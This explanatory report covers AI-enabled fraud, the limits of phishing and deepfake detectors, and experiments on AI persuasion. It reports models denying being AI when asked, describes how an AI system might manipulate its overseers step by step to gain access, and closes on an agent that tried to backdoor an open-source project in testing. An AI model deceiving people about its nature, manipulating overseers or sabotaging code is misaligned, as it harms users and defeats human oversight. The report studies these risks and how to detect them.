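These examples suggest four conditions for verification to protect someone:

- the claim is about something that is already true or false, such as who is calling or whether an invoice exists;
- the person can check it with a source that the persuader does not control;
- she makes the check, or a procedure makes it for her;
- the answer arrives before the harm.

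Ordinary impersonation fraud can meet all four conditions, but romance baiting often fails the second, even when the victim is careful. A successful withdrawal from the investment platform doesn't show that the platform is genuine, because the scammers control the payouts. Calling the new friend back doesn't help either, because the friend is one of the scammers. The victim would have to ask someone outside the relationship, such as a financial regulator, whether the platform is genuine.

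An AI that openly says it is an AI makes no false claim about its identity for a call-back to expose. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*, describes a study in which AI agents discussed politics by phone with American adults, from a sample of about 4,300. Participants' views on government spending shifted, more on defence than on aid to the poor. The calls involved no impersonation or payment that a check could have caught. Labels may not help much in such cases. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites a study whose title states that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects.

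The questions in the phone study included whether defence spending does more harm than good. A listener can look up how much the government spends, but she can't look up how to weigh submarines against hospitals. Forecasts are also hard to verify, because the evidence comes after the decision. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people's opinions roughly 10 points towards a candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A voter could check each fact in such a conversation, but few would spend an evening doing so, and a selection of true facts can still mislead.

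People can increasingly check one AI's advice by asking another, but this check is less independent the more often the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose one AI gives bad advice in 100 of 1,000 answers, and a second catches 80% of those, leaving 20. If both systems learned half of their mistakes from the same sources, the second might miss all 50 of those and catch 80% of the other 50, leaving 60. A manipulator could also plant false pages where both systems would find them. Asking a suspected AI about itself is even less reliable. Gressel and colleagues found that models from all the major vendors would pose as humans and deny being AI even when someone asked them directly.

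An engineer who oversees an AI system can verify some of what it tells him. If it reports that a program passed its tests, he can run the tests himself on a machine the system can't alter. He can judge but not verify its argument that broader access would be safe, because that is a forecast.

Slow influence also gives people less reason to check at any one moment. Gressel and colleagues point out that in romance baiting, each friendly message looks harmless by itself. The bank calls to confirm the payment only at the end, when the victim may vouch for it herself. The engineer faces the same difficulty if he grants one small permission a week. A colleague who doesn't work with the system could review all the permissions every few months and ask whether anyone would have approved them as a single request.

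## Is detection keeping up with AI-made deception, and would it work against manipulation?

Detection software can examine every message a person receives, which few people do themselves. It has kept up best with phishing emails, which criminals send in large numbers and some recipients report. It has done badly with friendly conversations that lead to fraud weeks later, and with fake videos made with new generators. Manipulation for purposes other than money usually looks more like the friendly conversations.

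### The evidence a detector can use

Companies look for fraud in message content, the history of senders and accounts, payment patterns and victims' reports, but few companies can see all four.

An email filter may compare a message's words and links with those of known frauds. When email programs blocked the spam that Heiding and colleagues first tried, they often did so because people had already reported the same text or links. This method has little to match when AI writes a new email for each recipient. AI-written phishing may also be harder to recognize by its wording. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing emails generated for the study with commercial language models shared more vocabulary with legitimate emails than older phishing emails did.

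Account history can expose a fraud whose messages look harmless. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, apparently in Cambodia, used to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. OpenAI banned them for activity consistent with a romance and investment scam, and Meta found related activity on its own platform. An email provider can also check whether the recipient has ever corresponded with the sender. In *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026), researchers gave language models the user's past legitimate emails and the reputation of any web addresses in the message, because the models often raised too many false alarms on their own.

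A bank can see the amount, recipient and timing of each payment. If a retired customer who has never bought cryptocurrency sends an exchange £500, then £5,000, then £40,000 within a month, the bank can hold the last payment. But the bank can't read the messages that led to the payments, so it may not be able to tell a victim from a customer who has decided to gamble on cryptocurrency.

Victims' reports come last, but developers need them to build the other defences. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) uses 3.8 million reported emails. Members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, submitted them over 13 months, and the group validated them. Each validated report is a *label*, a record that a particular message was fraudulent. Developers train and test detectors on such labels.

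### Phishing emails

Language models can be good at recognising phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails that Heiding and colleagues showed it, and did not flag any of the 18 legitimate ones. It caught all nine emails by human experts and all 301 that the researchers had generated with AI. It missed ten of the 53 everyday phishing emails from online databases, catching only 81% of them.

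The 97% therefore mostly measures detection of emails that the researchers' own tool wrote from a shared template. Claude often cited the sender's details as its reason for suspicion, so it might do better or worse with other senders. Eighteen legitimate emails are also too few to measure false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate email would still get all 18 right about one time in 20.

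A later test, *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), found many false alarms. On English emails, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 88.9% of the phishing and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the legitimate messages. GPT-4o caught the same share but wrongly flagged 10.0%, and Grok-3 caught all the phishing but wrongly flagged 24.1%. The percentages fit a test of nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so 88.9% means eight out of nine, and the false alarm rates are more reliable than the detection rates.

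Claude's false-alarm rate rose to 17.1% in Chinese, 24.7% in Hindi and 30.6% in Bangla. AI's clearest benefit to fraudsters is in languages they don't know, so defenders may be weakest in some of the languages where AI helps criminals most.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) found that two more recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen-2.5-72B, also detected phishing at high rates, although the results depended on whether the models saw metadata as well as the text. Both models struggled to separate spam from valid email, a distinction the researchers call subjective.

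### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one conversation in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are bad, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

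The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = *b* × *c* / [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

Here *b* is the share of conversations that are bad, *c* is the share of bad ones the detector catches, and *f* is the share of good ones it wrongly flags.

Catching 99% of the bad conversations instead of 95% would barely change the share of alarms that are right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would bring that share to about 49%. Applying the original detector only to a group of accounts in which one conversation in 100 is bad would have the same effect. A company could pick out such a group from account history or past reports, which is a good reason to combine kinds of evidence.

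The same arithmetic applies to the phishing test, where about 5% of the emails were phishing and two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 4's alarms in English were right. If one email in 1,000 were phishing, only about 4% of its alarms would be right.

### Friendly conversations

Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that AI companies offer to developers. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 romance-baiting conversations, each lasting seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day and ending before anyone asked for money. Human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism. The researchers also generated 250 conversations in each of three other categories. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

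| Conversations flagged | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers judged every flag in the romance-baiting conversations to be a mistake, so they put the true detection rate at zero. OpenAI's filter, for example, flagged an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

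OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language and missed every tax scam as well, so their failure says little about romance baiting in particular. Llama Guard's result is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams. Those messages contain threats and urgent demands, while the romance-baiting messages contained neither. A filter that checks messages one at a time can't detect a fraud if no single message shows signs of it.

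Long conversations also give such a filter more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a 280-message conversation has a 24% chance of at least one false flag.

Gressel and colleagues propose analysing the whole conversation for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money, but they did not test this. Before money comes up, a detector would have only the intimacy as a signal, and many honest couples also become close quickly.

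Anthropic disputed that the week-long chat experiment reflects its current protections. The company told Greenberg (2026), for *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, that the experiment used a model that is no longer available. It said it has since added fraud detection systems and a romance-scam test that it runs before every model launch. According to the company, Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, "responded appropriately" throughout 97% of the simulated conversations.

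The researchers replied that Anthropic's 97% figure probably covers whole scams, including the appeal for a fake investment, and not the friendly phase they had studied. If so, both results could be right. The 97% also measures how often Anthropic's model behaved well when someone tried to use it for a scam, while Gressel and colleagues tested separate filters from three other companies. Because it comes from simulated scams, the figure doesn't show how often Anthropic's detection systems would wrongly flag real users who are just lonely or in love.

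Anthropic's safety tests of Opus 5 suggest that long conversations are harder for the model, too. It refused all 300 single requests that broke the company's election rules. In 120 longer conversations, where a simulated user escalated step by step, it responded appropriately 91% of the time.

People also can't rely on a model to admit that it is AI. Every model in Gressel and colleagues' first test denied it, and Greenberg reports that they then repeated the test with newer models. Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted being AI when someone told them that using AI to deceive people was unethical. When someone simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it less than half the time and Claude never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not admit it in either case.

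### Fake videos and images

Deepfake detectors, which look for signs of AI in images, video or sound, do much worse on material from outside their developers' test collections. Researchers usually score them by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video detectors on clips of people speaking in public. The detectors had scored between 76% and 94% on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, but they scored between 44% and 70% on 2,420 clips from seven recent video generators. Two detectors with results broken down by generator type did about 22 points worse on commercial generators than on open ones.

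Human viewers did about as well as the best detector, which got about 36% wrong. The viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips, so their average error rate was also about 36%.

However, all nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, while the new generators create the entire scene. The clips were also silent and only five seconds long. The experiment shows that detectors don't transfer well to new kinds of fake, but a detector trained on newer examples might do better.

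*LOGER* (2026), a study of heavily degraded images, provides some evidence for that. A detector with varied training scored 74%, compared with 49% for one that coped badly with unfamiliar images. The general chatbots GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower still, at 43% and 44%.

Detectors also perform poorly on deepfakes in circulation. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024, in which open-source detectors' scores fell by about half and no commercial product reached 90% accuracy. According to *VendorBench-100* (2026), accuracy in that test was markedly lower than vendors claim. Several recent papers cite the same test, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a smaller drop for another detector, from about 99% on controlled collections to about 80% on fakes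 from the internet.

One likely reason is that detectors learn shortcuts. If all the fakes in a collection share an accidental feature, such as the type of file compression, a detector can score well by learning that feature. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

### What decides the contest

**Feedback** favours whichever side learns sooner what worked. Staff in the university training study reported 5.6% of phishing emails. At that rate, if a criminal sent the same email to 100,000 people, the provider would get about 5,600 reports and could block the remaining copies. If he sent each person a different email, about 94% of the emails would go unreported, and the provider would learn less about the others from each report.

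In romance baiting, scammers find out within hours whether a message got a reply, while investigators may hear of the case months later. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that poses as a victim and talks to scammers automatically. Systems like this could supply labelled conversations before anyone loses money, though only from scammers who engage with the fake victim.

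Writing about hidden instructions aimed at AI systems, Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give developers a false sense of security, because attackers adapt. But it adds that real attackers know less about the defences than testers do and that each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice them, which is also true of fraud.

**The cost of errors** affects how hard a company tries to detect scams. In the base-rate example, suppose that reviewing an alarm costs $20 and stopping a scam saves the victim $5,000. Reviewing all 1,094 alarms costs about $22,000, and stopping 95 scams saves $475,000, so the detector is worth using even though 91% of its alarms are false. A bank that has to refund its customers would pay for the reviews. A messaging company that owes victims nothing has less reason to, because it would bear the cost and annoy 999 innocent users while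 other people got the savings.

Defenders can correct their mistakes when they **later learn the truth**. Once fraud victims notice their loss, they can show investigators the whole conversation, including months of messages that looked innocent at the time. Defenders can train a detector on those messages only because the loss showed that they were part of a fraud.

### Detecting manipulation without a missing payment

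Manipulation often leaves no such evidence. If a chatbot turns 1,000 voters against a candidate with a slanted selection of facts, no bank account is emptied and few voters will complain. Their conversations stay in the records as ordinary political discussion, so a detector trained on those records would learn to treat such conversations as harmless.

Fact-checking software would also miss the chatbot if each of its statements were true. Heiding and colleagues observe that only the sender's intentions distinguish a good phishing email from a legitimate one. In phishing, the intention becomes clear when the link leads to a fake login page, but a slanted political argument may never lead to anything that reveals the intention behind it.

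Developers can label training examples for a manipulation detector by simulating manipulation or by asking people to judge real conversations. Simulations cover only the tactics their designers thought of. Human judges would often disagree about where strong persuasion ends and manipulation begins, just as people disagree about which emails are spam. A detector trained on one group's judgements might flag arguments that the group dislikes.

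Some defences against fraud should still help. The table gives a judgement for each, based on what the defender can see.

| Defence | Political influence | An AI system manipulating its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching reported text and links | Helps against copied material | Little use |
| Account history | Helps against networks of fake accounts, but not open campaigns | Little use for identity, since the overseers know who is writing |
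| Payment monitoring | Little use | No payments, but operators can monitor access and data transfers |
| Reports from targets | Weak, because many targets are content | Weak, for the same reason |
| Review of whole conversations | Possible only for whoever holds them | Possible, because operators can keep every message |

Account-based defences carry over best to influence campaigns, because they don't depend on anyone judging the arguments. But they may face capable opponents. In an Anthropic test, a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training ran simulated influence campaigns on platforms that banned accounts and limited their activity. Its median scores in two scenarios were 23.5 and 26 out of 32. Anthropic judged that the model would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign, and the standard version refused the task.

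An AI developer checking whether its own system is manipulating staff has some advantages over a bank or messaging service. It can record everything the system writes and does, and it has far fewer conversations to check. If staff have 2,000 conversations with the system a month, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 20 false alarms, which one colleague could review. The developer can also compare what the system told an engineer with what the logs show it did. A false report would contradict the logs, and that contradiction could be used to label the report as deceptive, much as a missing payment can be used to label a fraud. But this comparison would miss a one-sided argument that won the system broader access using only true statements, because nothing in it would contradict the logs.

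## What do persuasion experiments show that fraud data cannot?

Persuasion experiments can measure how often one-sided arguments change people's minds, which fraud records can't show. Researchers ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation, then compare them with people who talked about something else. AI has changed opinions in many such experiments, and in typed conversation it has done so more effectively than skilled people. But opinions and actions respond to different things, so evidence about political persuasion doesn't reliably predict the effects of fraud, or vice versa.

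### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg (Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute) and his colleagues. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and published their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

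The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Every group of humans moved opinions less than the AI systems did.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
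| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI average.

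In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. They then chose how much of the £1 to give to the charity. People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more.

The paper's figure of "more than three times as effective" is the ratio of these two increases, not of the total amounts given. If the control group gave 40p on average, the totals would be about 61p for the AI and 47p for the canvassers, so the AI would have raised only 1.3 times as much. The ratio is also imprecise because the canvassers' effect was small and uncertain. Given the published margins of error, the AI's effect could be from about twice to more than ten times the canvassers'.

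### Speed and quantity

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, the researchers held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and length. They also gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

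The coached debaters and the slowed AI tied, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. This was mostly because the limits on the AI lowered its results by 4.2 points. Coaching raised the debaters' results by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

Hackenburg and his colleagues think the AI's lead came from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

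That figure is a correlation between group averages, and the tie suggests that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they still made only four or five, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made more than twice as many. They may have chosen better claims, or the AI's claims may have become less persuasive when it had to fit them into short messages.

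The AI's advantage in typing speed should shrink in speech. The human debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people talk at roughly 150, and an AI on the telephone can't go much faster and still be understood. The experiment also stopped people from pasting prepared text, which scam workers do routinely. The size of the AI's lead is therefore a poor guide to voice fraud and scripted fraud. It should apply best to typed conversations in which a person has to compose each answer.

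### More facts, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger project, had already pointed to information as the main means of persuasion. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, randomly assigning the AI one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The appeal to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

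The size of the model mattered less than its training. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but trained differently were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to choose from at least 12 draft replies and sent the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o.

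The more persuasive conversations were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Participants therefore read roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation in the first case and at most about two in the second. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

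The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps. The contest with human experts provides better evidence, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants who received a larger share of false claims were also hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

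An AI can therefore persuade without lying, but its listeners mostly won't notice if it does. Someone who has accepted a false figure for the cost of housing asylum seekers may never discover the mistake, though fact-checking software could have caught many false claims in these conversations.

### From belief to action

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind studies that King summarised, which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants first gave their view on a public policy, said how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or said which of two food supplements they preferred.

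About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to an AI with a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency. In the other half, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants could take actions they believed were real, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus of a few dollars.

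The percentages below come from the study's counts. "Switched" covers only people who had started on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Read cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
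| Policy: donated from a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed stated views much more than it changed what people did with money. The differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. The result for investing is clear but hard to interpret, because any bonus that participants invested went into the mix of funds they had already chosen. Investing it shows confidence in that mix, whether or not the AI had recommended it. The cards were also one-sided, so the table shows how much more effect an AI conversation had than a one-sided card, rather than the AI's whole effect.

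Manipulative tactics added little in finance and policy. In the policy conversations, they appeared in 30% of the AI's messages when the researchers asked for them and 9% when they didn't, but the results were almost the same. In the health conversations, 55% of participants switched when the researchers asked for the tactics, compared with 41% when they didn't. But the AI without those instructions was also duller in these conversations, and participants rated it as less knowledgeable, so the tactics may not explain the difference.

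Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of opinion, while attacks on another group and doubts about outside sources correlated with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences, since the AI may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. The correlations also provide little evidence about a caller who uses fear to get bail money within the hour, because he needs the victim to panic rather than to reconsider an opinion.

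*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured action more directly. The study recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI systems urge them to sign one of eight real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI persuasion raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

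In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most of eight strategies but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. Neither experiment found a correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing, but one would have been hard to detect because all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing.

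Opinions also moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Fraud is more like getting supporters to sign, because a scammer looks for someone who already wants a companion or a good investment and gets that person to act. But signing a petition is much easier than sending someone your savings. Researchers therefore can't use measured shifts in political opinion to predict how many people will pay a scammer, or counts of scam victims to predict how many voters will change their minds.

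### Why personal detail helps phishing more than argument

Personalisation nearly doubled clicks on phishing emails in Braunschweig, but it added almost nothing in the political experiments of 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their AI systems the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that came with nine further facts, such as age and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. The gain in Braunschweig was about 4.5 percentage points, so the results conflict even when both are expressed in points.

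This is probably because the two kinds of message need detail for different purposes. A phishing email has to make a false sender believable, and a correct detail about the reader's work can do that. Readers judge a political argument by its reasons, which are equally good or bad whoever sends them.

If this is right, the identity of the persuader should matter little in an argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment on immigration policy. The chatbot told some participants it was human and others it was an AI. Its overall effect was 0.36 on a five-point scale, and the difference in effect between the two groups was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.06.

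The explanation also predicts that phishing benefits most from details an outsider is unlikely to know. The Brigham Young survey fits this prediction, because only the emails that named a coworker and a shared project were clearly more convincing than the most generic ones.

The Braunschweig result fits less well. Those emails came from invented strangers, so personal details could not make the sender look like someone the reader knew. The details could make an unexpected invitation look plausible, or simply make it interesting. People don't read every email they receive, and they are more likely to read one on a subject relevant to them. Participants in the political experiments had already agreed to read, so personalisation could not help in this way.

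A chatbot can also adapt to each person without advance information about them. If a participant says she worries about hospital waiting times, the AI can address that worry in its next message, whereas a phishing email is a single attempt. The political experiments therefore measured what advance information adds to a conversation that is already partly personal.

The political evidence is also mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others that found messages tailored by AI to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. They suggest that researchers may be using the word "personalisation" to mean different things.

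False identities thus probably explain part of the gap, and attention and conversation may explain the rest. To separate these causes, researchers could send voters unsolicited political messages, some personalised and some not, and record who replies and who changes their mind. If attention is the reason, personalisation would bring in more replies but have little further effect on opinions.

An AI system trying to win over its overseer might benefit less from years of knowledge about him than from making arguments he has no time to check. Unlike voters, the overseer can defend himself by setting the terms of the conversation. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages removed its lead over the debaters, and a company could impose similar limits whenever a system argues for more access. These limits would not stop a good short argument from persuading the overseer, and they would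 make the system slower to work with.

### Would the effects survive outside a study?

**Paid participants stay and read.** The people in these experiments had signed up for surveys and expected to spend time on them. In the 2025 experiments they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. They were evidently interested once a conversation had started, but the experiments don't show how many people who hadn't signed up would start one.

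Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot about politics. Even with an offer of $1 for taking part, the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement had only 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, or fewer than one per 100 people.

A fraudster could accept that rate. The 73 conversations cost about $3.60 each in advertising and gift cards. If one in 100 led to a $2,000 theft, he would take in $20 per conversation. A campaigner can't recover the cost from the people he persuades.

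A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that the suppliers of such systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for. Fraud offers little evidence about this danger because scammers have to find their own victims.

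**The effects fade.** In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, support for the policy was about 13 percentage points higher immediately after the conversation and about 5 points higher five weeks later. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained after one month. The contest with experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a level indistinguishable from zero.

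The campaign in the earlier example lost its election when a quarter of its converts changed their minds again, and these experiments suggest that more than half could do so within a month. A campaign could respond by talking to voters in the last few days before the election, or by talking to them repeatedly, though none of these studies tested whether repetition makes the effect last. Fraud victims are helped little when the effect fades, because they have usually paid by then.

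**Voters also hear from the other side.** Participants in these experiments heard one persuader before giving an opinion, while voters also hear from the other party, newspapers and relatives. If both parties used equally good chatbots on the same voters, their effects might largely cancel out. Opposing messages may already explain some of the fading, since participants spent months exposed to ordinary politics before the last follow-up.

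Opponents, however, can only answer arguments they know about. The other side can reply to a television advertisement the next day because it is public, but a chatbot's conversations are private, and the AI can give each voter a different argument. One side may also be able to reach more voters than the other. None of these experiments let a rival respond, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain if one did. Fraud data doesn't help much here, because usually nobody is paid to argue against the scammer, although bank clerks occasionally do.

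### The price of a vote

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for YouTube video advertisements. The chatbot estimate is the cost per conversation, $2.39 to $3.68 depending on how the campaign recruits people, divided by a lasting effect of 5 percentage points.

The comparison assumes that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside a survey while campaign videos would keep only 1% of theirs, which strongly favours the chatbot. In the experiments, where people had to watch the videos, the videos were about as persuasive as the chatbot. Real viewers pay less attention, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the videos' effect would remain outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often have very small effects.

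The results change greatly under other assumptions:

| Share of the survey effect that remains | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement 1%, chatbot 100% (the study's assumption) | $100 | $48–74 |
| Advertisement 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $341–526 |

Someone who has chosen to talk to a chatbot is paying more attention than someone shown an advertisement before a video, so the chatbot should lose less of its effect. But if the median expert is right about advertisements, the chatbot costs more even if it loses none.

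Cheaper AI would barely change these figures, because running the model cost only about five cents per conversation. Nearly all the money went to recruiting and paying participants. Doubling the model's lasting effect would halve the price per vote, but the campaign would still need to find people to talk to. The researchers calculate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. They consider this a possible upper limit, because people may respond more readily to a university than to a political campaign.

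### Evidence from real elections

Researchers have also run experiments about real candidates during election campaigns. In the United States in 2024, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Chen and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared a chatbot directly with videos, but they tested persuasion about policies rather than candidates.

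The Spokesman-Review reports that about one in 25 American participants said the conversation had moved them to support the AI's candidate. In the Canadian and Polish experiments of 2025, about one in ten said so. Factual claims were again more persuasive than talk about personality, but Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* notes that some of those claims were wrong even though the researchers had told the AI to be truthful. These participants reported their preference soon after the conversation, and the experiments did not record how they voted.

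Campaigns have meanwhile begun to use the technology. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts and the company Convos had an AI assistant text voters they had identified as undecided. The assistant offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, who won, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. She might have won without the assistant, and no one appears to have published a comparison between voters who received the messages and similar voters who did not.

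WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that it is hard to tell how many American campaigns use AI to text voters. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told the station that a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when someone replies. Using AI this way makes the conversations cheap but doesn't increase the number of people who answer.

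Campaigns could measure the effect of their messages themselves by not sending them to a random tenth of the voters on their list. American voter records list who turned out, so comparing the two groups would show whether the messages brought more people to the polls. The ballot is secret, so the campaign would have to survey both groups to learn whether the messages changed anyone's choice.

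## Which findings should hold for more capable systems, and which should not?

More capable AI will remove some limits on deception and leave others in place. Deception is limited by the labour it takes, the persuader's skill, practical steps such as opening accounts and moving money, and the target's resistance. AI is already reducing the labour required. Models' skill at persuasion has improved slowly as they have grown, and practical steps should remain a limit wherever an institution has to approve them. Resistance is the hardest to judge, because most of the evidence comes from short conversations with strangers and from people who noticed that they had been defrauded.

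### Labour

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The research organisation METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how many hours a human professional would need. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) cites METR's finding that this length doubled about every seven months for six years. By November 2025 it had reached almost five hours for the leading model, and models released in 2026 have gone further. In July 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get harmful code into a real software project, according to *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026).

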